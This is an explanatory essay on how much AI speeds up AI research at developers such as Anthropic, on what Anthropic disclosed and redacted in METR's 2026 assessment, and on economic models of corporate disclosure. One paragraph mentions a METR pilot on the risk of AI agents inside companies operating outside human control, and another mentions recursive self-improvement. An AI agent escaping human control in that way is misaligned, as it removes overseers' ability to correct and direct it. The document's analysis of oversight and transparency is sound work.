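# Why AI developers and governments may conceal how much AI speeds up AI research

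## What an AI research speedup is and what disclosing one means

An AI research speedup is how many times faster a developer makes AI progress because AI systems do part of the research. At a speedup of 2, the developer makes as much progress in one year as it would have made in two without help from AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) defines this research as the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. It includes collecting data, devising training procedures, designing hardware and building tools for models to use.

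In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that a machine smarter than its makers would set off an "intelligence explosion". Companies such as Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now use new models in their own research before releasing them. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In July 2025 Toner and her co-authors held a workshop for people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Some participants expected rapid progress towards full automation and others expected an early plateau, but most accepted that runaway acceleration was possible. Toner and colleagues warn that it could happen in secret inside a company, with few outward signs until the resulting systems were deployed.

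### From faster coding to faster progress

Public claims about AI and research mix up several quantities, and the differences between them are large.

Coding is only part of AI research, so making it faster speeds up the whole by less. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them and analysing the results. Suppose that coding takes half of the working time on a project and that AI makes coding four times faster. If the project used to take 1 unit of time, coding now takes 0.125 and everything else still takes 0.5. The total is 0.625, which makes the project 1/0.625 = 1.6 times faster. In general, if a share p of the work becomes k times faster, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Even instantaneous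 coding would only double the pace in this example, because the other half of the work would remain. Anthropic ran into this effect when its models produced more code and human review of that code became a bottleneck.

The calculation wrongly assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. When AI makes code easier to write, staff write more of it, including code that nobody would have bothered with before. The amount of code therefore grows faster than its usefulness, and Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, separates speed from value for this reason. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand but matters little to the project, which is a huge gain in speed with almost no gain in value.

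"Productivity" is slippery even when everyone has value in mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to a claim about Anthropic's Mythos model, distinguishes at least three meanings of a fourfold gain:

- everyone at the company does everything four times faster, meetings and thinking included (Redwood's term is "serial labor acceleration");
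- the company has four times as many people of the same quality;
- last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first is worth much more than the second, because a team of four rarely gets four times as much done as one person. The third can be true even when the first is far from true, because last week's tasks already include the dashboards.

Then there is compute, the supply of computing power. Researchers have to test their ideas, and each test occupies chips. Staff who think faster but have no more chips end up waiting for them. Some progress also comes simply from training models on more chips, and faster staff do nothing for that part. Redwood Research offers a rough model. The pace of research on algorithms equals the speed of labor raised to the power 0.55, times experiment compute raised to the power 0.45. Such research accounts for about two thirds of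 AI progress, and larger training runs account for the rest. Applied to the hypothetical developer above, with its compute unchanged, the model gives this:

| What speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Coding | 4 |
| Staff work as a whole | 1.6 |
| Research on algorithms | about 1.3 |
| AI progress (the AI research speedup) | about 1.2 |

A spokesperson could quote any of these numbers without saying anything false.

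The exponents are guesses, and the estimated speedup depends heavily on them. If staff really did everything four times faster, Redwood's preferred values would give a speedup of about 1.75. Redwood also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give about 1.3 and 2.1. Saying that AI has doubled overall progress is a much stronger claim than saying it has doubled staff productivity, because on Redwood's numbers AI must make staff more than five times faster before progress doubles. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts the requirement at four to nine times, rising to nearly ten after some months at the faster pace, because researchers then use up the easy discoveries sooner and each new one takes more work.

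Faster improvement in a developer's models is also different from an AI research speedup, because it can come from buying more chips or from a good idea by human researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability, and traced it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. That finding shows that progress sped up, but not whether AI did any of the research. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets two conditions for what it calls dramatic acceleration. As Cotra summarises them, capabilities must advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be AI rather than extra compute. The second condition is harder to assess, because nobody can observe how fast the same developer would have moved,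 with the same people and chips, if its AI systems had done none of the work.

### The figure, the evidence and the method

A developer that has estimated its speedup has information at three levels. One is the headline figure, which gives the speedup as a single number or range. In November 2026, METR published something close to a headline figure for Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models around twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

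The supporting evidence is the internal data used to estimate that figure. For example, according to METR's list, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic showed METR measurements from several phases of training, the compute used by each area of training, benchmark scores for internal models (those a developer uses but has not released), analyses of the speedup, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff. Chan and colleagues propose fourteen metrics that developers could track, including how researchers spend their hours, how compute is divided between activities, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval.

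They also judge how sensitive each metric is. They rate benchmark scores low because developers with strong results already publish them to attract customers and recruits, though they may leave out weak ones. Experiments comparing AI working alone with mixed teams of people and AI rate somewhat higher because either result can embarrass a company. If the mixed teams do far better, the company's advertising for its AI agents looks inflated, and if AI does better alone, the public may start to worry about unemployment or an intelligence explosion.

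The method is whatever produces the speedup and could work for somebody else. At the 2025 workshop, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand new training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. That is far more than one person could have built. A competitor would learn something to try from this account, and much less from hearing only that the company had a speedup of 2x.

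The levels overlap more than their definitions suggest. A breakdown of compute use counts as evidence, but it may also reveal something about the method. If a developer suddenly starts using a third of its chips to run AI agents inside the company, an informed reader can guess what is speeding up its research.

A developer can disclose each level to five audiences: the public, rivals, investors, evaluators and governments. Publication reaches all of them at once, so a developer can't inform the public without informing its rivals. A company can brief investors privately before it sells shares to the public. After that, much of what it tells them goes into public filings because of securities law. Evaluators such as METR can examine internal data under an agreement about what they may publish. Governments can take reports in confidence, and Chan and colleagues suggest that they set up systems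 for this, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. The measures they suggest reporting include the distribution of compute and the share of research spending that goes to compute instead of people. Because a developer can tell a government everything and the public nothing, a complaint about secrecy has to specify what information is missing and who lacks it.

### Silence, lies and what lies between

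Suppose a developer's staff have carefully studied its speedup and believe it is about 2. The developer has at least six ways to keep outsiders from learning this.

| Form | Hypothetical case | What an outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | The company's yearly safety report has no passage on speedups. | Nothing, and perhaps no suspicion that anything exists |
| Vagueness | The chief executive tells a conference that AI has "transformed" the company's research. | A claim too loose to check |
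| Redaction | The company publishes the figure 2 and blacks out the data behind it. | A figure to take on trust, and a visible gap |
| Understatement | The company reports 1.3, having counted only the models it has released. | A number that is too low |
| Overstatement | The company advertises 4, the factor by which coding became faster. | A number that is too high |
| Lying | The company tells a regulator that it has looked for a speedup and found none. | A false belief |

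A company lies only if it believes its statement is false, but it can understate or overstate its speedup without believing that. In both cases here, the company accurately answered a different question from the one being asked, and it may have misled itself too. A disclosure can also be vague because it was rushed. Redwood Research complained that Anthropic had published a fourfold productivity figure without making clear what it measured, and a hurried survey would explain that as well as an intent to mislead would.

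When a developer redacts information rather than silently omitting it, readers know that something is missing, and they know more if a third party can describe the gap. Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was removed. A report with no redactions may still leave out most of the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on an Anthropic risk report from February of that year, notes that the company had not asked for comment on any specific redactions. The risk report still relied substantially on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a staff survey that the public could not see.

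### What the developer itself knows

Outsiders see released models, published benchmark scores and whatever else a company chooses to tell them. Toner and colleagues say the public evidence depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases". The developer also sees its internal models. Mowshowitz points out that, from Anthropic's public models alone, one could argue that the pace was steady apart from a single jump at Mythos, but adding the internal models to the same chart shows acceleration. The developer also has records of how its staff spend their time and how it uses its chips, and it knows which experiments failed.

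None of this is enough to know the speedup. The cleanest way to measure AI's effect on individual work, which is one part of the speedup, is an experiment that randomly allows AI on some tasks and forbids it on others. METR (2026) found in February that such experiments were becoming unreliable. More and more software developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably lowered the estimates by removing the people who gained most. Time spent on each task had also become hard to measure, since some participants ran several AI agents at once and no longer worked on tasks separately.

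Surveys cost less and have the opposite bias. METR reports that people in an early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by an average of 40 percentage points. A developer that surveys its own staff has the same problem. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, citing the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing.

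Better access reduces the uncertainty only partly. After about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, METR wrote that much of the evidence the company had redacted had more than one plausible interpretation, and that researchers on both sides remained significantly uncertain. More data may not settle the matter either, because the experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about how AI research works and could each keep their view after seeing the same new numbers.

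A developer that does not know its speedup cannot conceal it, but it can still withhold its compute records, survey answers and the scores of its unreleased models. If its best estimate is a wide range, such as 1.3 to 3, it can also give a regulator the low end and an investor the high end, and defend both. Or it can choose not to measure its speedup, which hides nothing but leaves outsiders just as uninformed as concealment would.

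When a developer or government conceals something it knows, the questions are who gains and how the concealment affects everyone else.

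## What Anthropic published and withheld about its speedup in 2026

Anthropic is the best documented case of a developer choosing what to reveal about its speedup. In 2026 the company published two risk reports that discuss the automation of research, and it let METR check the second against internal data. It then removed most of the evidence METR had found useful, and in December it had to defend that decision to a British parliamentary committee.

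### Two versions of the August report

Anthropic's risk reports assess how its models could contribute to a catastrophe, and one section covers models that automate research and development. METR reviewed that section of the first report, from February, and accepted its conclusion but not its argument, objecting that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speedup before full automation. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the company based on the report's evidence alone, but that other evidence, including its own tests of the model, had persuaded it.

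The second report came out on August 14 and covered the period to July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic held this rating with noticeably less conviction than before, because the models scored so well on its best task-based tests that the tests could barely measure further improvement.

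METR also received a private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

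The public wording matched Anthropic's central estimate, and a company that suspects its estimate is too high has some justification for not rounding it up. But readers of the public version could not tell whether the speedup was 1.3 or 1.97, or learn that Anthropic considered it plausible that the figure was above 2, the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review came out on November 5, twelve weeks after the risk report.

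### METR's assessment

METR published its assessment of the speedup on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises how METR worked. Between August 12 and October 29, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees worked at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen people there and looked at benchmark scores, compute records, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

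Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. METR did get their benchmark scores and, as Brinsa notes, the dates when most Anthropic employees could first use them. METR could use those dates to place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Mowshowitz points out that the additional models raised the estimated acceleration to about 1.9, from about 1.7 in one of Anthropic's own system cards, the documents a developer publishes alongside a new model.

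METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled concerns well-specified tasks and takes March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Most of the team agreed with it, though not everyone did. The benchmark evidence for the finding comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmarks into one score. The main figures, as Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report them, are these:

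| METR's figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| 1.9 | Growth of AECI scores since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
| 1.5 to 2.8 | The 95% confidence interval around 1.9 |
| 1.1 to 2.9 | The range under other choices of analysis |
| 1.4 | The same comparison with models from all developers included |
| 1.3 to 3 | Overall rates that would not have surprised METR |
| About 80% | The share of the current acceleration that METR attributes to AI |

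The confidence interval understates how uncertain the estimate is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate also depends on which models are included and on what METR assumes about the spread of task difficulty. Under different assumptions about that spread, the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

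METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier model scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case a trend that includes their models is a poor measure of Anthropic's progress.

These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, not with the same company working without AI, so none of them is itself an AI research speedup. The 80% figure allows a rough conversion. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain 1 unit of capability a year and now gain 1.9. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, then without AI the gain would have been 1.18. The speedup is 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. Replacing 1.9 with 1.1 or 2.9 gives a speedup of about 1.1 or 2.1. All of these results would be somewhat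 higher if AI was already helping before October 2025. So METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled does not by itself refute Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research.

The 80% is METR's own subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea could take two days, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup. In informal polls on the company's chat system, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, finds the average surprisingly close to the roughly tenfold gain she thinks is now needed to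 double overall progress.

METR was more confident in ruling out the alternative explanation that Anthropic had simply started adding training compute faster. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began, and that AI became the main cause later. Even in October 2026, AI working alone could not yet produce major advances in the parts of training that matter most, although researchers saw "signs of life".

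METR also listed ways its estimate could be wrong. It would be too low if the automation of research is closer than it appears. It would be too high if other causes explain more of the change, or if Anthropic had an unusually slow period before October 2025 that made the following year look fast by comparison. A single unusually good model could also look like a change in the trend, although the newer unreleased models made that explanation less likely. The benchmarks were close to saturation and consist largely of tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, accepts these caveats but still considers the central finding significant, partly because METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

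### The redactions

Anthropic made extensive use of its right to remove non-public information, and METR was allowed to tell readers that it had done so. METR says it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says that the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

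According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (how much a developer's methods are improving, apart from any increase in compute), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can therefore see little support for two of METR's central conclusions. METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but Cotra notes that Anthropic removed the reasons. METR also found nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration, but the analysis of bottlenecks is missing, as Mowshowitz complains. The conclusion that progress roughly doubled is better supported, because the AECI analysis is public.

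Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential material that might speed up rival developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, defended the redactions on X. He granted that they would make METR's conclusions harder for outsiders to check, but said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

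This reason is more convincing for some of the withheld material than for the rest. An account of which bottlenecks Anthropic ran into, and which turned out not to matter, could save a competitor months of trial and error. An estimate of algorithmic progress contains no technique, though rivals would learn from a large one how much there is still to find. Forecasts for a future model would help them time their own releases. METR has seen all of the material and could say which passages would be useful to a rival, but saying so might reveal what Anthropic had removed.

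For now the public has to trust METR, so its independence matters. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Needing that access gives METR a reason to soften its criticism, although its complaint about the redactions suggests that this did not silence it.

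METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion, so this information is missing even though no finding about it was redacted.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, since METR says its conclusions rest on more than AECI. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and outsiders can't judge whether it chose the best one.

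### Requests for the full report

Days after the assessment came out, Mowshowitz backed a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version. He also thought a heavily redacted report was better than none, and was willing to accept the redactions if Anthropic would not have allowed the investigation otherwise.

In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to request an unredacted copy of METR's report. Anthropic refused on December 4 in a letter from its head for the UK and Ireland, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions, and she called the findings serious. She described the redacted information as "highly commercially sensitive"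 and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic would therefore give the committee neither the unredacted report nor the redacted information separately.

White conceded that the redactions will make METR's work hard for outsiders to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company was still assessing. She also pointed out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on companies in September to "pace the frontier", and had just proposed that legislation include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Enforcing such a limit would require someone outside the companies to measure the speed, and the redacted material includes some of the best available measurements. Anthropic can consistently support a limit and withhold this material, because a company that wants the whole industry to slow down has a reason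 not to publish anything that would help its rivals go faster.

Byrne (2026) replied by letter that day with a narrower request, for a confidential copy by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that this "does not preclude its confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee". He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced the concern that AI companies put competition with one another ahead of public safety.

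After the second letter, the part of Anthropic's argument about publication no longer applies. A committee of MPs does not train AI models, so a confidential copy would help a rival only if somebody leaked it. A leak is a real danger, and Anthropic may also fear that if one legislature received a copy, others would ask for one. Neither concern appears in White's letter.

### What other developers have disclosed

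Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that it drew this criticism by revealing more than it had to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* made this argument in August, before METR's assessment came out. He had expected little from the risk reports but changed his mind because the company was volunteering alarming information. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the most embarrassing example, a failure that left the company's safeguards against biological weapons off for some conversations for eleven months. The August report also revealed that Anthropic had an unreleased model it did not plan to ship. Mowshowitz's praise held only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it."

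Anthropic has also published estimates of the speedup itself in its system cards. In one from late September, it put the speedup at 1.5 or more. METR called its access to data on Anthropic's research process "unprecedented", which implies that no other developer had previously let it see as much. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with METR on pilot risk assessments and given it free access to their models, but for a different purpose.

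The closest comparison is a pilot from early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The resulting report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examines the risk that AI agents inside these companies might start operating outside human control. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI's redactions to METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 mattered even less. Answering a reader's question for METR, Sato said that OpenAI had redacted some details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report, and that none of these redactions had affected the conclusions.

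The other companies had less reason to redact, because an assessment of whether agents might escape control can reach its conclusions without describing how a company makes its research faster. Anthropic's redactions stand out partly because it let METR study that more sensitive subject, so it would be unfair to conclude that the other companies are more open.

The pilot also let companies withdraw without public notice, so readers of the finished report cannot tell whether another company joined, disliked what METR was finding and pulled out. This probably makes companies more willing to join, since they can try the process without risking a damaging headline. But if the companies with the worst results are the ones that leave, the published results look better than the full set would.

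### What Anthropic's choices suggest about its motives

The November redactions fit the reason Anthropic gave for them. Anthropic removed details that competitors might use but let METR publish the most alarming conclusions, that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main cause. A company whose main aim was to avoid public alarm or new regulation would have objected most to those conclusions.

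White and McCandlish both describe the redacted information as commercially sensitive and as something that could speed up other developers. The first concern is about Anthropic's own position, and the second can be about everyone's safety. The same redactions address both, because information that helps a rival catch up reduces Anthropic's lead and also speeds up the race. Outsiders can't tell from the redactions which concern mattered more to the people who made them, and those people may not have had to choose.

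Competition explains the August wording less well. A rival that read "roughly two" instead of "not yet by a factor of 2" would have learned nothing about how to go faster, though it might have felt more pressure to try. Anthropic may have preferred to report a speedup below 2 because that number appears in its own policy. Or its staff may have reported a central estimate and left out the uncertainty, as busy people often do. Bot Mutiny's account gives no reason for abandoning the check on compute. The split of compute between safety and other work could embarrass a company that presents itself as careful, but competitors can also learn something about its methods from figures on compute.

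Seeing the redacted pages would settle some of this, because an expert could judge how much they would help a competitor. It would not show how Anthropic would have behaved if METR had found something worse. We also can't learn much from this case about developers that have never allowed such an assessment. A company with something worse to hide would have had little reason to let METR in for eleven weeks, so Anthropic's motives may well be more defensible than those of a developer that discloses nothing about its speedup.

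## Why silence looks like bad news, and when it does not

When a developer publishes nothing about how much AI speeds up its research, outsiders have to guess why. Buyers face the same problem when a seller knows more than they do, and economists have a well-developed theory of it. The theory starts from a 1981 result that, under certain conditions, a seller will reveal everything it knows, including the bad news, because buyers would assume the worst if it stayed silent.

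### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a merchant selling a closed box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. The merchant knows the number and may be as vague as he likes, but he cannot lie. If he says there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because with more he could have named a higher minimum and charged more. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. Vagueness never earns him more than the truth would, so he may as well state the number. The result holds even though Grossman made the merchant a monopolist whose customers never come back, which gives him the strongest temptation to mislead them.

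With many sellers, the reasoning takes several steps. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes by Smith, gives the example of students who can choose whether to reveal their grade averages, which are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose that at first only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer then assumes that a silent student has the average of all the others, 2.9. This underestimates students between 2.9 and 3.8, so they reveal their grades too. The remaining silent students average 2.45, which gives everyone above 2.45 a reason to reveal their grades. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain from disclosure. Economists call this unraveling. If investors reasoned this way about AI developers, and valued a company more the faster its research ran, they would assume that a developer that didn't report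 a speedup had none.

In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), Milgrom proved a similar result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or hide each one. If buyers would underestimate a product, the salesman can show them all the data, so in the end they underestimate no product. Buyers who understand the salesman's motives are also right on average, so if they never underestimate a product, they never overestimate one either. Hiding data therefore gains the salesman nothing. Milgrom calls the buyers' attitude "extreme skepticism".

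This argument works only if buyers can check what sellers tell them. Buyers can count apples, but in Grossman's example they can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, because "best" is too vague. A chief executive's claim that AI has transformed the company's research is also too vague to check. Even a precise figure is hard to check, since METR had access to internal data and could still give only a wide range for Anthropic. If investors can't tell true figures from false ones, any developer can announce a speedup of 3. A developer with a large speedup then gains little by announcing it, and investors can conclude little from another developer's silence. When buyers can't check quality, Grossman's sellers can offer a warranty against breakdowns. It is hard to see what an AI developer could offer as a warranty on its speedup.

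The argument also assumes that disclosure is free and that everyone knows the company has the information. Often, neither assumption holds for AI developers.

### When disclosure has a cost

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure to the theory. This cost may be the price of an audit, but for AI developers the more important kind is the proprietary cost, the loss a company suffers because competitors act on what it discloses.

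Suppose a company's value v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, disclosure costs c, and companies worth less than some threshold t stay silent. Investors know this, so they value a silent company at the average of the range from 0 to t, which is t/2. A company that discloses keeps v − c, so it discloses if v − c is at least t/2. A company worth exactly t does equally well either way, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c.

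If disclosure costs 0.1, companies worth less than 0.2 stay silent and investors value them at 0.1. Unraveling begins as before but stops early. If all companies were silent, investors would value each at 0.5, and those worth at least 0.6 would disclose. The average of the rest would then be 0.3, so companies worth 0.4 or more would disclose too, and so on down to 0.2. Below 0.2, disclosing would raise a company's valuation by less than it costs. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no company discloses.

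Silence is still bad news in this model, but less bad, because investors cannot tell a company worth 0.02 from one worth 0.19. The second would have disclosed if disclosure cost nothing.

Smith points out that companies in this position would prefer to commit in advance never to disclose. Investors value companies correctly on average whether or not they disclose, so disclosure raises some companies' prices and lowers others', and the companies as a group lose the cost of disclosing. An AI developer could therefore benefit from a policy of never discussing its speedup. Investors would have no reason to treat its silence as bad news, provided they believed it would also stay silent about a good result.

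### When outsiders doubt that the company knows

Milgrom noted that his result holds only if buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would change the share price but not the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors are unsure whether a manager has the information, and a manager who lacks it cannot prove so.

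Keep the values between 0 and 1 and make disclosure free again, but suppose that with probability p the company does not know its own value. A silent company may then be ignorant, in which case it is worth 0.5 on average, or it may know that it is worth less than t, in which case it is worth t/2 on average. Investors weight the two cases by how common they are among silent companies. At the threshold, a company gets the same price from silence as from disclosure:

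t = (p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × t × t/2) / (p + (1 − p) × t)

The solution is t = √p / (1 + √p). If p is 1/4, companies that know they are worth less than 1/3 stay silent. Half of all silent companies then don't know their worth, and the other half hide among them. Even if p is 1%, informed companies worth less than about 0.09 can hide this way.

Smith shows that the threshold is always below the average value, so this kind of doubt protects only companies whose news is worse than investors expected. If investors expected a developer to have a speedup of 2, for example, a speedup of 1.5 is bad news.

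Smith suggests Dye's model for cases such as drug trials, where investors do not know when results will arrive, and Verrecchia's for cases where managers obviously have the information. Speedups fall between the two. Investors can be confident that a developer has compute records and benchmark scores, but not that anyone has used them to estimate the speedup. A developer can keep investors unsure by choosing not to measure its speedup. It removes this doubt when it publishes an estimate or, as Anthropic did, lets an evaluator report that it has the data. A government could remove the doubt for all developers by requiring them to track the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose.

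### Why the fastest developer may stay silent

In both models, companies reveal good news and hide bad news. In Verrecchia's model, this result depends on the cost of disclosure being the same for every company, an assumption that Smith says is often criticized. It is especially doubtful for AI speedups. Admitting a speedup of 1, meaning no speedup, gives rivals nothing to respond to, while a developer that reveals a speedup of 3 shows them what is possible and has a larger lead to lose if they catch up.

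Suppose there are three types of developer, with these invented numbers:

| Speedup | Probability | Company value | Cost of disclosure | Value after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 150 | 10 | 140 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 300 | 210 | 90 |

If all developers stayed silent, investors would value each at the average, 0.6 × 100 + 0.3 × 150 + 0.1 × 300 = 135. A developer with a speedup of 1.5 would do better by disclosing, which leaves it with 140. Investors would then know that a silent developer is either the slowest type or the fastest, and would value it at (0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 300) / 0.7, or about 129. The slowest would get 100 by disclosing and the fastest would get 90, so both stay silent. This is the only combination of choices in which no developer can do better by changing its own.

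The slowest developer gains 29 because investors might mistake it for the fastest. The fastest is worth 300 but priced at 129, which it accepts because disclosure would leave it with even less.

The result depends on that cost of 210, which is 70% of the fastest developer's value. If the cost were below about 171, the fastest developer would disclose, investors would know that any silent developer was the slowest, and unraveling would be complete. Publishing a headline figure is unlikely to cost a company most of its value, since a rival cannot reproduce the speedup from the figure alone. Revealing the method might, because a rival could then reproduce the speedup, which would remove much of the advantage that made the company valuable. The example therefore fits silence about the method, and about evidence that would reveal it, better than silence about the figure.

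For disclosure costs between about 171 and 200, the outcome depends on what investors expect, and two different expectations can each be self-fulfilling. At a cost of 190, the fastest developer would keep 110 after disclosure. If investors assume that silent developers are slow, they value a silent developer at 100, so the fastest discloses. If investors think a silent developer could be either the slowest or the fastest, they value it at 129, so the fastest stays silent.

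In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) analyse such cases in general and argue that markets should settle on the outcome with less disclosure. Companies could ask investors to read silence more generously, and this reading would be accurate because exactly the companies that benefited from it would then stay silent. They also show that multiplying all values and all costs by the same number leaves disclosure unchanged. Larger sums of money in AI should therefore not by themselves make developers more secretive, unless disclosure also destroys a larger share of a company's value.

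Other models produce similar patterns. Smith describes a 1990 model by Wagenhofer in which companies reveal only moderately good news because very good news can provoke someone into harming them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) finds that more advanced AI developers withhold safety warnings more often because they lose more when a rival speeds up. All these results assume that rivals respond to good news in a way that hurts the company. If a large speedup discouraged rivals instead, the fastest developer would have good reason to advertise it.

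### What outsiders can infer

In the three-type example, silence rules out only the middle type. It therefore raises the probability that a developer has a speedup of 3 from 10% to about 14%, and the probability that it has no speedup from 60% to about 86%. The expected value of the company falls from 135 to 129, so investors should pay slightly less for it. A regulator who worries about runaway acceleration should become more concerned, even though the developer most likely has no speedup.

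In practice, outsiders also have to guess what disclosure would cost a company, so Bertomeu and colleagues treat that cost as random and known only to the company. If the cost has a single fixed value, their model becomes Verrecchia's. If it is either zero or infinite, their model becomes Dye's, because a company facing an infinite cost stays silent, just like a company without the information. A silent developer may therefore have a small speedup, no estimate of its speedup, or a secret that would be damaging to reveal.

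A developer's past behavior helps to distinguish the possible reasons for its silence. If it used to publish estimates of how much AI speeds up its research and then stops, it can't easily claim to have no estimate. If its models are also improving quickly, it is less likely to be hiding a disappointing result, and the best remaining explanation is that publishing the estimate would help its rivals. That explanation is weak, though, if the developer also withholds information that no rival could use.

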